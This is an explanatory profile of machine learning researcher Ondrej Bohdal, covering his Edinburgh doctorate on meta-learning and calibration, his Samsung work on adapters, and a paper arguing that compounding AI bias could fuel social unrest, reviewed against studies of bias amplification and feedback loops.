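# Ondrej Bohdal: career and research on meta-learning, fairness and adapting AI models

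## Education, positions and collaborators

Ondrej Bohdal is a machine learning researcher at Samsung Research in the United Kingdom who works on personalizing generative AI. Before Samsung, Bohdal spent almost nine years at the University of Edinburgh as an undergraduate, then a doctoral student, then a postdoctoral researcher.

Bohdal's doctoral thesis, *Meta-Learning Algorithms and Applications* (2023), is about meta-learning, which uses data to improve the learning process itself, for instance by learning good training settings that a person would otherwise have to guess. One application was calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In a side project from the same years, *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023), Bohdal, Timothy Hospedales, Philip Torr and Fazl Barez argued that biased AI systems could contribute to social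 unrest. Most of the later papers start from large models trained by others and explore efficient ways to make them fairer, safer or more useful on a phone.

Nearly all of Bohdal's research is about how people train models and alter them afterwards, and very little of it proposes a new kind of model. This section therefore explains the basics of training before describing Bohdal's career.

### How training works

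A neural network is a long chain of mathematical operations that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". The operations contain adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models*, Bohdal, Ceritli and colleagues (2026) class even models with one to five billion parameters as small and suitable for a phone.

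At the start the parameters are random, and the network's answers are worthless. Training improves them in a loop. A program feeds the network some examples with known answers and computes a score for how wrong the outputs are, the loss. It then works out, for each parameter, whether raising or lowering it would shrink the loss, moves every parameter a small step in the better direction, and goes on to the next examples. In the notation of the thesis, the whole procedure is a search for

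θ* = argmin_θ L(D_train; θ, ω)

where θ stands for the parameters, D_train for the training examples and L for the loss. The result, θ*, is the set of parameter values that makes the loss on those examples as small as possible.

The remaining symbol, ω, stands for the hyperparameters, which Bohdal also calls meta-parameters. These are settings that control how training runs and that the training loop itself never changes. One example is the learning rate, which sets the size of each small step. If the steps are too big, the network repeatedly overshoots good values; if they are too small, training is slow. People commonly try several values and compare the resulting networks on a separate set of examples, the validation set. A third set, the test set, stays unused until the end to give an unbiased estimate of how the network does on new examples. Trying values this way works for three or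 four settings but is hopeless for thousands or millions, as there would be if every training example had its own adjustable weight in the loss. That is a large part of Bohdal's case for learning hyperparameters automatically.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model for a particular purpose. It uses the same loop but starts from the existing parameters instead of random ones, and it usually needs far fewer examples. A hospital might take a network that already recognizes everyday objects and fine-tune it on X-rays. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the parameters, so each new purpose produces another full-sized copy of the model, and a phone doesn't have room for these copies. In *K-Merge*, a post on Samsung's research blog, Bohdal and Ozay describe how developers commonly solve this problem by freezing the original model and training only a small added module, called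 an adapter, for each task, such as summarizing emails or translating.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Bohdal and colleagues give the example of a medical model that is trained on images from one brand of scanner and then used in a hospital with another brand. If the test images also came from the first scanner, even an excellent test score is no guide to how well the model will work in the new hospital. Training doesn't prevent the problem either, because it only measures the loss on the training examples. Distribution shift can also affect fairness, since a model that serves two groups of patients equally well in one hospital may not do so in another.

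### Edinburgh and the internships, 2015 to 2024

Bohdal entered the second year of Edinburgh's BSc in Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics in September 2015 and graduated with first-class honours in May 2018, according to the career history on Bohdal's home page. Steve Renals supervised the honours project, *Penalizing Confident Neural Networks*. The project was closely related to calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, which Bohdal worked on again in the doctorate. Bohdal spent the summers as a software engineering intern, at Metaswitch in 2016, JPMorgan Chase in 2017 and Amazon's Edinburgh office in 2018.

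In September 2018 Bohdal joined the university's Centre for Doctoral Training in Data Science, a programme that began with a one-year research master's degree and continued into the PhD. Bohdal's CV from about May 2024 lists an MSc by Research until September 2019, awarded with distinction for work that included a thesis called *Multi-Domain Meta-Learning*, and the PhD from then on. The home page combines the two degrees in one entry that ends in February 2024. Hospedales supervised both, and Bohdal worked on meta-learning from the first year.

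Bohdal did two company internships in the middle of the PhD. The first, from July to October 2021, was at Amazon Web Services in Berlin, hosted by Giovanni Zappella. Bohdal worked there on hyperparameter optimization and neural architecture search, the automated choice of a network's layout, and developed a method called PASHA, which became a chapter of the thesis. The second was a part-time internship at the Samsung AI Center in Cambridge from November 2021 to April 2022, hosted by Da Li. It focused on source-free domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to shifted data without using the data that trained it. Bohdal developed three methods for this, one of which appeared at WACV, a computer vision conference, and the other two at workshops. During the Samsung internship, from January to March 2022, Bohdal also had a placement at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute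 for data science and AI.

Bohdal's thesis, *Meta-learning algorithms and applications*, has 2023 on its title page, but the University of Edinburgh issued it on 16 February 2024. The university's record lists three advisers: Hospedales, Hakan Bilen and Amos Storkey. Hospedales presumably did the day-to-day supervision, since Bohdal thanks no one else as supervisor and neither Bilen nor Storkey co-authored anything on Bohdal's publication list. The examiners were Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg, a leading figure in automated machine learning, and Siddharth Narayanaswamy of Edinburgh.

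Most of the funding for Bohdal's doctoral work was public. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK government funder, and the university paid for the doctoral training centre that supported Bohdal. The Turing Institute contributed through its placement scheme. Samsung AI Center and Amazon Web Services supported the work during the internships.

Bohdal was a postdoctoral research associate, again under Hospedales, from May 2023 to May 2024, and had held the post for nine months when the university issued the thesis. The work covered multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), diffusion models (which generate images), fairness and calibration. The fairness paper dates from the transition between the PhD and this post. Bohdal counts it in the thesis among seven further publications from the PhD years that the thesis leaves out, but the paper's first page lists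 Bohdal as a research associate.

### The people behind the papers

Hospedales was Bohdal's regular collaborator during the Edinburgh years and co-authored 16 of the 25 entries on Bohdal's publication list as of April 2026. He is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh, where he leads the Machine Intelligence Research group, and he also heads Samsung's AI research centre in Cambridge. He gives his Samsung title as "VP AI, Head of Samsung AI Research Europe". He held both posts by 2023, since the fairness paper lists him as an Edinburgh professor and head of the Cambridge centre.

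Hospedales's group at Edinburgh and the Samsung centre shared people. Da Li, who hosted Bohdal at Samsung, is also a senior member of the Edinburgh group. Bohdal had therefore worked at Samsung, with people connected to that group, two and a half years before taking a job there. But the job is at a different site and in a different team, and Hospedales is not an author of any of the papers Bohdal has written with the new team.

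Several of the other Edinburgh co-authors came through the same group, and each goes with a particular strand of the work:

- Yongxin Yang took a PhD with Hospedales between 2013 and 2017 and later joined the faculty at Surrey and then at Queen Mary University of London. Yang co-wrote three of the early meta-learning papers, including the ones on the efficient algorithm EvoGrad and on calibration, and later a paper on the safety of vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.
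- Da Li worked with Bohdal mostly on distribution shift, during the Samsung internship and after it.
- Yongshuo Zong, a doctoral student in the group, led that same safety paper in 2024. Zong and Bohdal were also joint first authors of a benchmark that measures how well vision-language models learn from examples in their input.
- Raman Dutt, another doctoral student, works on medical images. With Bohdal, Dutt wrote one paper on fine-tuning medical models so that they are fair and another on stopping image generators from memorizing patients' scans.

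Torr and Barez each appear on Bohdal's publication list only once, for the 2023 fairness paper. Barez was then a doctoral student at Edinburgh and a visiting student at Oxford, and Torr was a professor in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. Bohdal and Barez, both at the very start of their research careers, were the primary contributors, while Hospedales and Torr helped to improve the ideas.

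Barez has worked full-time on AI safety since the PhD, becoming a research fellow in the Torr Vision Group at Oxford, where he led the group's safety research. The University of Oxford's page *Fazl Barez* now lists him as a senior researcher who leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab, with a focus on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. The lab is part of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Dr Fazl Barez*, which also lists his earlier work as a research consultant at the AI company Anthropic.

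### Samsung, and the words "AI safety"

Bohdal became a senior researcher at Samsung Research in May 2024, at its office in Staines-upon-Thames, just west of London. The papers call it Samsung R&D Institute UK. Mete Ozay leads the team, and an older version of Bohdal's home page listed Umberto Michieli and Ozay as managers. Both co-authored all seven Samsung papers on the publication list, and Taha Ceritli co-authored four of them. All three also worked on the 2026 paper by Bohdal and colleagues on reducing many adapters to the few that a phone can store.

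Bohdal's CV from about May 2024 listed the topics of the postdoctoral work as "multimodal large language models, AI safety, fairness, uncertainty calibration and out-of-distribution generalization" (the last means coping with distribution shift). In April 2026, Bohdal's home page listed much the same topics for the same job, but added diffusion models and left out AI safety. The omission does not necessarily mean that Bohdal no longer cared for the "AI safety" label after moving into industry.

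The dates don't support that. Bohdal's home page from the spring of 2024 didn't mention AI safety either, though it dates from within a few weeks of the CV, which did. A CV goes to particular readers, and Bohdal may have thought they would be interested, but the wording doesn't show whether that was the reason.

The papers are better evidence of a change. In 2023 and 2024 Bohdal co-wrote work on fairness in society, fairness in medical imaging and the safety of vision-language models. None of the eight Samsung papers has fairness or safety in its title. They are about adapters, storage and getting good results from small models, which are roughly the topics one would expect from a phone maker. However, the ELLIS profile *Ondrej Bohdal* still listed "Bias and Fairness" as a research interest in August 2026, alongside foundation models (large models trained for general use) and natural language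 processing. ELLIS is a pan-European network of AI researchers. Bohdal and Barez are members, and Hospedales is a fellow.

That profile is also the most recent sign of where Bohdal works, and it lists Samsung R&D Institute UK. The publication record is consistent with this. Samsung Research dates Bohdal's paper at ICASSP, a signal processing conference, to 4 May 2026 and the K-Merge paper at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, to 2 July 2026. There is no sign of a newer position, though a move in autumn 2026 might not be recorded yet.

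## Meta-learning and calibration: the doctoral research

Ordinary training finds good parameters θ while the hyperparameters ω stay wherever a person set them. Meta-learning wraps a second search around this one. The inner problem is training as before, with some given ω:

θ*(ω) = argmin_θ L_train(θ, ω)

The outer problem is to find the ω that leads to the best trained model, judged by its loss on validation examples that the inner training never touched:

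ω* = argmin_ω L_val(θ*(ω))

In the thesis, Bohdal uses a toy problem that can be solved by hand. The model has one parameter, x. Its training loss is (x − 1)² + ωx², where ω sets the strength of a penalty on large values of x, and its validation loss is (x − 0.5)². Training ends at x = 1/(1 + ω), which is 1 without the penalty. The validation loss is lowest at x = 0.5, so the best choice is ω = 1.

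### Why the outer gradient is expensive

A real network has no such formula for the end point of training. To improve ω, a program needs the slope of the validation loss with respect to ω, known as the hypergradient. In the usual case ω affects the validation loss only through the trained parameters, and the chain rule gives

dL_val/dω = (∂L_val/∂θ*) · (∂θ*/∂ω)

The factor ∂L_val/∂θ* is easy to compute because ordinary training computes the same kind of gradient at every step. It is harder to compute ∂θ*/∂ω, which measures how much the trained parameters would change if ω changed. Computing it exactly requires working backwards through the entire training run after every change to ω.

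Most practical methods therefore pretend that training consists of a single step, θ* = θ − α ∂L_train/∂θ, where α is the learning rate. They alternate between one step on the model and one on the hyperparameters. The standard version of this shortcut, from 2016, is called T1−T2. Substituting the single step into the chain rule gives

dL_val/dω = −α (∂L_val/∂θ*) · (∂²L_train/∂θ∂ω)

This contains a second derivative, the gradient of a gradient. For a model with half a million parameters and 10,000 hyperparameters, the full table of these derivatives would have five billion entries. Software avoids computing the full table, but it still has to record every operation used to compute the first gradient and then work back through that longer record. The extra memory is often a bigger problem than the extra time, because a model that barely fits on a graphics card for ordinary training no longer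 fits for meta-learning.

### EvoGrad

Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *EvoGrad*, got rid of the second derivative by replacing the pretend training step with something that involves no gradient at all. The procedure for one update of ω is as follows:

1. Make K copies of the current model and add a little random noise to each copy's parameters, so that θ_k = θ + ε_k.
2. Compute the training loss ℓ_k of each copy, using the current ω.
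3. Turn the losses into weights that sum to one, w = softmax(−ℓ/τ). Copies with a lower loss get a larger weight, and τ controls how much larger.
4. Blend the copies into one model, θ* = w₁θ₁ + … + w_Kθ_K.
5. Compute the validation loss of the blend and its gradient with respect to ω.

Changing ω changes the copies' losses, which changes the weights, the blend and finally the validation loss. Because steps 1 to 4 contain no gradients, step 5 needs only a first derivative. The program then discards the blend and updates the real model with an ordinary training step.

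The main experiments used just two copies, which gives a rough estimate because two copies differ in only one random direction. On the toy problem, the estimates scattered widely around the true slope but followed its trend, and they scattered less with 100 copies. In a slightly harder test, a network trained on upright handwritten digits was tested on digits rotated by 30 degrees. Its accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 98.4% on upright digits. When EvoGrad learned a rotation to apply to the training images, the rotation averaged 28.5 degrees and accuracy on the rotated digits rose to 98.1%.

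Bohdal and the co-authors then replaced T1−T2 with EvoGrad in three existing meta-learning systems. One system learns thousands of noise settings that help a network recognize new categories, such as bird species, from a few examples. Another learns how much weight to give each training example when many labels are wrong. The third transfers the ability to find names in text from English to languages with little training data.

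| Task | Memory, T1−T2 | Memory, EvoGrad | Time per epoch, T1−T2 | Time per epoch, EvoGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New categories, 1 example each | 8.3 GB | 4.8 GB | 167 s | 92 s |
| New categories, 5 examples each | 8.5 GB | 5.3 GB | 255 s | 116 s |
| Wrong labels (CIFAR-10 photographs) | 0.9 GB | 0.4 GB | 145 s | 99 s |
| Names in text | 17.1 GB | 12.5 GB | 4,746 s | 3,448 s |

With EvoGrad, accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, for instance, the network reached 87.7% with EvoGrad, 85.9% with T1−T2 in Bohdal's own rerun, and 70.8% without meta-learning.

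The saved memory also allowed a 34-layer network to fit on a 12 GB card, whereas only a 10-layer one fit with T1−T2. The larger network beat the smaller one in six of eight comparisons, but never by more than 2.2 percentage points.

EvoGrad can't tune the learning rate, because step 2 only works if ω appears in the training loss. It also shares the main weakness of T1−T2, short-horizon bias, meaning that the hyperparameters that help most over the next step are not necessarily the best for the whole run. The scaling experiment stopped at about 11 million parameters, roughly a hundredth of the size of the smallest language models that Bohdal now adapts for phones. EvoGrad already had competition by early 2024. The thesis mentions SAMA, a 2023 method that also avoids second derivatives and can spread the work over several graphics cards.

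### PASHA

Trying combinations of even a few hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, is expensive too. Bohdal estimates that testing 50 combinations on BERT, a 340-million-parameter language model from 2018, would cost around $500,000.

A common way to save computation is successive halving, which trains every candidate briefly, drops the worst, trains the survivors for longer and repeats. ASHA, a popular version, lets several machines do this in parallel without waiting for one another. With typical settings, the best third advance each time, and the rounds end after 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 epochs, and so on up to a maximum that the user chooses in advance. To be safe, users tend to set this maximum far too high.

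*PASHA* (Bohdal, Balles and colleagues, 2022) made the ceiling adjustable. The search starts with a low ceiling and compares the ranking of the candidates in the top two rounds. If the order is the same, the search stops, because more training is unlikely to change the winner. If the order has changed, the ceiling goes up by one round.

But two nearly equal candidates can keep swapping places by chance, and the search would then never stop. PASHA therefore treats candidates as tied when their scores differ by less than a tolerance ε. It estimates ε from pairs that swap places and then swap back, assuming that the gap between them is noise. The tolerance turned out to be essential. When Bohdal and the co-authors required an exact ranking in one test on small images, the search ran to the full 200 epochs and was only 1.1 times as fast as ASHA.

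The main experiments compared 256 candidates per search. The researchers also included a simple baseline that trained every candidate for one epoch and picked the best performer.

| Search | Hours, ASHA | Hours, PASHA | Accuracy, ASHA | Accuracy, PASHA | Accuracy, one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network layout, CIFAR-100 photographs | 3.2 | 0.9 | 71.7% | 71.8% | 65.6% |
| Training settings, ImageNet photographs | 7.3 | 3.8 | 75.1% | 73.4% | 63.4% |
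| Training settings, German–English translation | 43.7 | 2.8 | 62.7% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

The headline result, a 15.5-fold speedup on translation, is also the least convincing. The one-epoch baseline did slightly better than PASHA there and took 0.6 hours. ASHA's ceiling in that search was over 1,300 epochs, so much of the speedup reflects an unnecessarily high ceiling. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet results are better evidence, because one epoch was clearly not enough there and PASHA trained for longer. On ImageNet, the speedup came with a loss of almost two points of accuracy. On a further benchmark with at most 50 epochs per candidate, PASHA had few chances to stop early and was at best 1.4 times as fast.

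PASHA was the method in the thesis with the clearest route into everyday use, because it became part of Syne Tune, an open-source library for hyperparameter search.

### Calibration

If a network is well calibrated, a hospital can sensibly send its low-confidence cases to a doctor. Modern networks tend to be overconfident.

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

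ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, and each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.05.

ECE can't be minimized directly by gradient descent, because a prediction is either in a bin or not, and either right or wrong. A small change in the network usually changes neither its bin nor its correctness, and occasionally makes one of them jump. In *Meta-Calibration*, Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021) used smooth approximations of both. Each prediction belongs partly to every bin, though almost entirely to the correct one. To estimate accuracy, the method computes the rank of the true answer by counting how many other answers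 scored higher, with a smooth curve in place of each yes-or-no comparison. Accuracy is then max(0, 2 − rank), which is 1 if the true answer came first and 0 if it came second or lower. The resulting measure, DECE, tracked real ECE closely throughout training.

Adding DECE to the ordinary training loss would help little, because networks become almost perfectly calibrated on their training examples anyway, and the miscalibration appears on new examples. The meta-learning approach therefore uses DECE alongside the usual validation loss in the outer problem, while the inner training stays conventional.

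Here the hyperparameters control label smoothing. Normally the target for a photograph of a cat is 100% cat, which pushes the network towards extreme confidence. Label smoothing changes the target to, say, 95% cat and spreads the rest over the other categories. Meta-Calibration learns how much to smooth each category and how to distribute the remainder, a total of 10,000 settings for 100 categories. It assigned much of the remainder for cats to dogs and much of the remainder for cars to trucks.

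Bohdal and co-authors tested the method on ten combinations of dataset and network and compared it with ordinary training and five other ways of improving calibration. It had the lowest ECE in eight of the ten. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced ECE from 4.2% to 1.2% for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and from 18.6% to 2.6% for a text classifier.

There are several reasons not to make too much of this:

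- Accuracy suffered a little. Meta-Calibration had the worst average rank of the seven methods on error rate, and in one case errors rose from 20.4% to 22.4%. Part of this may be because it sets aside an extra tenth of the training data for the outer problem.
- An older and much cheaper fix does nearly as well. Temperature scaling divides a finished network's raw scores by a single number chosen on validation data. It brought the ordinary text classifier down to 2.9%.
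- DECE itself may not be doing most of the work. With only the usual validation loss in the outer problem, ECE on CIFAR-10 was 1.3% instead of 1.2%, well within the variation between runs. The bulk of the gain seems to come from learning the smoothing at all.
- Training took between two and five times as long. Bohdal suggests EvoGrad as a way to reduce this, but the experiments used T1−T2.

The advantage mostly disappeared under distribution shift. On photographs with artificial fog, blur and similar damage, the method's average ECE was 3.0%, compared with 3.1% for a fixed amount of label smoothing. Some other methods did far better on the hardest kind of damage.

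Within two years, other researchers had used DECE in 3D mapping and extended the meta-learning idea to few-shot problems. Temperature scaling, the simpler fix, has had at least as much appeal for large pretrained models. When researchers found in 2023 that CLIP, a widely used model linking images and text, was miscalibrated, they proposed a variant of temperature scaling.

Label smoothing is one of many ways to disturb training on purpose. In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) compared thirteen of them on images, tables and text, tuning each separately. Most improved accuracy in image classification, but not necessarily calibration. Label smoothing and MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, improved only accuracy. The best choices for images were simple cropping and flipping and a stronger set of distortions called AugMix, which cut ECE on CIFAR-10 to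 a half or a third. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was the best choice for text.

In the study's image classification tests, the methods ranked similarly by error on clean and damaged pictures (an average rank correlation of 0.86), but their ranking by ECE was far less stable (0.50). A method chosen for its calibration on clean test data may therefore be a poor choice after the data shifts. The damage was mostly synthetic and the networks were small by current standards, so the methods that did best here may not do best on large pretrained models.

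### Few-shot learning and Meta Omnium

Few-shot learning, the best-known use of meta-learning, means learning a new category or task from a handful of examples. The outer loop runs over many small practice tasks, each with a few labelled examples to learn from and others to test on. One famous method, MAML, learns starting parameters that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps. Another, the prototypical network, learns to turn images into lists of numbers so that similar images are close together. It then averages the lists for each category's examples and assigns a new image to the category with the nearest average, with no further training.

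Researchers had mostly tested such methods on one type of task at a time. In *Meta Omnium*, Bohdal, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked whether any of them could handle several. Their benchmark combines image classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and keypoint localization (finding, for example, an animal's joints). Some datasets are used for meta-training and others only for testing. A fourth type of task, predicting numbers such as an object's angle, is kept out of training. The collection takes up 3.1 GB, compared with 210 GB for the earlier Meta-Dataset, so it is small enough for a university group to use.

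Prototypical networks, the fastest of the nine methods tested, did best when each of the three types of task had its own model, and tied for first with a MAML variant when one model had to learn all three. This went against a common view that methods like MAML, which adjust the model's parameters for every new task, would cope better with unfamiliar data.

Learning across task types mostly didn't bring the hoped-for benefit. Prototypical networks scored 75.8% on familiar segmentation datasets when trained on segmentation alone, but 63.3% when trained on all task types. On the held-out number-prediction tasks, several results were no better than always guessing the average. These findings don't rule out such transfer, because the experiments used one fairly small 18-layer network with simple output layers, and Bohdal and colleagues deliberately left out more elaborate methods.

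### Adapting without further training

In *Feed-Forward Latent Domain Adaptation*, Bohdal, Li and colleagues (2022) applied meta-learning to distribution shift on devices such as phones and cameras. A device usually has a pool of its own recent images that could help the model adjust, but further training on the device would be slow, and not every image is relevant. Their method adds a cross-attention module, which compares the current image with each one in the pool and gives more weight to the useful ones. For example, an image from a different camera might help if its content is similar, while one from the same camera at the opposite time of day might do harm. The module learns to do this once, on a server, from several sets of images with different conditions, so the device only has to run the model forwards. The researchers report gains on synthetic and real data, though the method presumably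 depends on the server's training conditions resembling the shifts that occur on devices.

### What became of these methods

Large language models changed few-shot learning more than any new meta-learning algorithm did. In what is known as in-context learning, a user puts a few examples in the prompt and the model picks up the pattern with no change to its parameters. Bohdal discussed this in the thesis and soon began working on it, including on the benchmark with Zong, published at ICLR in 2025.

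Some ideas from Bohdal's doctoral research reappear in his 2025 papers, although none of the nine on his publication list has EvoGrad, PASHA or Meta-Calibration in its title. One paper automates the choice of which parameters to fine-tune in medical image generators, which is a kind of hyperparameter search. Another, LoRA.rar, merges adapters for image generation using a hypernetwork, a network whose output helps to set up another network. In the EvoGrad work, Bohdal had been sceptical of hypernetworks because generating all the parameters of a good model is so hard, but merging two small adapters is much easier.

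It is unclear how widely other people still use the doctoral methods in 2026. EvoGrad and Meta-Calibration both require that someone is training a network and has the resources to adjust thousands of settings along the way. Most of Bohdal's own work no longer meets those conditions.

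## The argument that unfair AI could destabilize society

*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* is an argument about what could happen if institutions rely on biased AI for a long time, whereas Bohdal's doctoral papers propose and test methods. Bohdal and the co-authors wrote it for the third Stanford Existential Risks Conference in April 2023. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. The conference's special focus was how one risk can amplify another, according to Stanford FSI's event announcement, *Stanford Existential Risks Conference* (2023).

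The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI models tend to amplify the biases in their training data.
2. Their decisions change people's lives, and therefore the data that will train later models.
3. Bias grows from one generation of models to the next.
4. Harms in hiring, credit, justice and health care reinforce one another.
5. Institutions that depend on these systems can't easily withdraw them.
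6. The resulting grievances combine with other stressors, such as climate change, and lead to unrest.
7. Unrest in many countries at once could endanger civilization.

Bohdal and the co-authors claim only that unfair AI could destabilize society, and they think people can prevent it. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps of the argument than for the later ones.

### What counts as fair

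A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which decisions should not discriminate. Deleting it from the data is not enough to make a model fair, because other details, such as a postcode, can reveal it. Researchers therefore compare a model's decisions across groups, and there are several ways to do so:

- **Demographic parity:** the model selects the same share of each group.
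- **Equal opportunity:** the model selects the same share of the qualified people in each group.
- **Equalized odds:** the model meets equal opportunity and also selects the same share of the unqualified people in each group.

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and that 60 of the applicants from A and 20 of those from B are qualified. Three hiring systems might choose as follows:

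| Definition met | Hired from A | Hired from B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity only | 30 qualified, 0 unqualified | 20 qualified, 10 unqualified |
| Equal opportunity only | 45 qualified, 20 unqualified | 15 qualified, 8 unqualified |
| Equalized odds | 45 qualified, 4 unqualified | 15 qualified, 8 unqualified |

The parity system hires 30% of each group, but it turns away half of the qualified people in A and none of those in B. The equal-opportunity system hires 75% of the qualified people in both groups, but it also hires 50% of the unqualified people in A and 10% of those in B. The equalized-odds system hires unqualified people at the same rate in both groups, but overall it hires 49% of A and 23% of B.

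No clever design can avoid this conflict. If a system hires a share t of qualified people and a share f of unqualified people, and a share q of the group is qualified, its overall hiring rate is

t·q + f·(1 − q)

If t and f are the same for both groups, the rates can match only if q is also the same or if t = f, which means the system ignores qualifications.

The conflict also arises in practice. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that it was equally well calibrated for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

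Equal opportunity and equalized odds also depend on who counts as qualified. A University of Washington lesson on fairness describes equal opportunity as protection from unfair rejection "with respect to the historical data". If past managers wrongly rejected good candidates from group B, the records may label those candidates unqualified, and the test won't detect the injustice.

Bohdal and the co-authors also want the gap between groups to stay small under distribution shift, for instance when US hospitals of varying quality adopt a system trained at a few prestigious ones. They cite several studies in which fairness methods failed under such shifts, including one on medical images by Zong, Yang and Hospedales. They think adapting the model to each new site is more promising than hoping for a model that works everywhere, and they suggest methods like Bohdal's feed-forward adaptation.

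### How models amplify bias and change their own data

*Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) defines bias amplification as a model worsening the biases in its training data. If 70% of the cooks in the training photographs are women and the model labels 85% of cooks as women, it has amplified the bias.

One reason is that exaggerating a pattern can make a model more accurate. Suppose 70% of cooks in a set of photographs are women, and the model can't tell from a blurry photograph whether a cook is a man or a woman. It is right 70% of the time if it always answers "woman", but only 58% of the time if it answers "woman" at random in 70% of cases. Balancing the dataset doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because one group may be harder to learn about. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes two real-world examples in which gaps between groups were worse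 than expected even with a balanced dataset. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact theory of such effects for ridge regression, a simple statistical method that can stand in for a neural network under simplified conditions.

The next step in the argument is that a model's decisions affect later data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of feedback loop and checks them against 27 papers. In one example, a speech recognition system ends up receiving input only from native speakers, so its new training data make it even worse for everyone else. A lender can also make a predicted default more likely by charging a higher interest rate to someone a model rates as risky. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) gives a similar example from criminal justice, in which a high risk score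 leads to a longer sentence, which damages the offender's social and economic position.

AI can also change the people who produce the data. TUN's *Study Reveals AI Systems Amplify Human Biases, Prompting Feedback Loop* reports on experiments by researchers including Moshe Glickman of University College London. After interacting with a gender-biased AI, participants were more likely to overestimate men's performance. Other participants saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed too many white men, and then more often picked white men as likely financial managers. The experiments measured individual judgements, not how much an institution's decisions would drift over several years.

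Feedback can also correct a bias. If a lender's model wrongly rates a group as risky but the lender still lends to some of its members, their repayments will show that the model is wrong. The bias is dangerous when the model's mistakes keep the lender from getting this evidence, as when the lender rejects the whole group, or when the mistakes make the prediction come true.

### Does the bias compound?

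A toy model shows what compounding would mean. If each new generation of AI multiplies the bias by the same factor, then

b_n = b_0 · (1 + r)^n

where b_0 is the initial gap between two groups, r is the amplification rate and n is the number of generations. Take an initial gap of 2 percentage points. With r = 5%, the gap after ten generations is 3.3 points; with r = 20%, it is 12.4 points. Both rates are illustrations, not measurements.

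The formula can't hold indefinitely, since at 20% the gap would exceed 100 points by the 22nd generation. It also assumes that r is positive and constant, which is the point in dispute. If r is zero, the bias stays the same, and if r is negative, it shrinks.

Laufer's *Modeling Feedback Effects in Repeat Use Risk Assessments* simulates courts that score the same people repeatedly. It uses a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball and returns it with another of the same colour, so that early luck influences later draws. A bias too small to detect in a single test could grow into a visible difference between groups. But in a standard Pólya urn the proportions eventually settle, because each added ball changes them less than the one before, so this kind of feedback can do lasting harm without growing exponentially.

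In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto studied when amplification happens in models whose outputs end up in later training data. They found that it depends closely on whether the outputs behave like samples from the original data. In the example of the cooks, a model that answers "woman" 70% of the time passes on roughly that proportion, while one that always picks the more likely answer passes on 100%.

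This connects to Bohdal's work on calibration. A calibrated model would report 70% confidence in the blurry case, but its user may still treat every 70% as a yes. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) similarly argues that calibration is not enough to prevent amplified disparities, partly because it may not survive later processing of the scores.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) is the most direct recent test. The researchers trained a language model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training data for the next round. In some runs it continued from the opening words of real biographies, and in others it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. Each round, the researchers either kept training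 the same model or started again from the original.

For each profession, they measured how much better the model recognized it for one sex than for the other. Their bias score is the average of the squared differences, so a higher score means more bias.

| Setting | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
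| Same model, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Original model each round, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Original model each round, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Bias was clearly higher after five rounds in three of the four settings. In the top row, the increase corresponds to r = 8% per round in the toy model, but nearly all of it came in two jumps. Training on the human biographies, before any synthetic text, had also raised the score from 10.3 to 13.2.

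The model in the second row may have ended up with a smaller gap because it had become bad at recognizing everyone's profession, rather than because the bias corrected itself. By the fifth round, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 42% to 25%, about what random guessing would achieve.

The other bias tests also gave mixed results. In the top-row setting, one measure of gender stereotypes doubled, but on another test the share of stereotypical sentences that the model preferred fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%. The experiment covers only one small model, one dataset and gender bias. Each round also used entirely new synthetic data, whereas a developer can keep some human-written text in the training data. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier work in which enough human data prevented or reduced model collapse, the general loss of quality from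 training on AI output. Human data might also limit the growth of bias.

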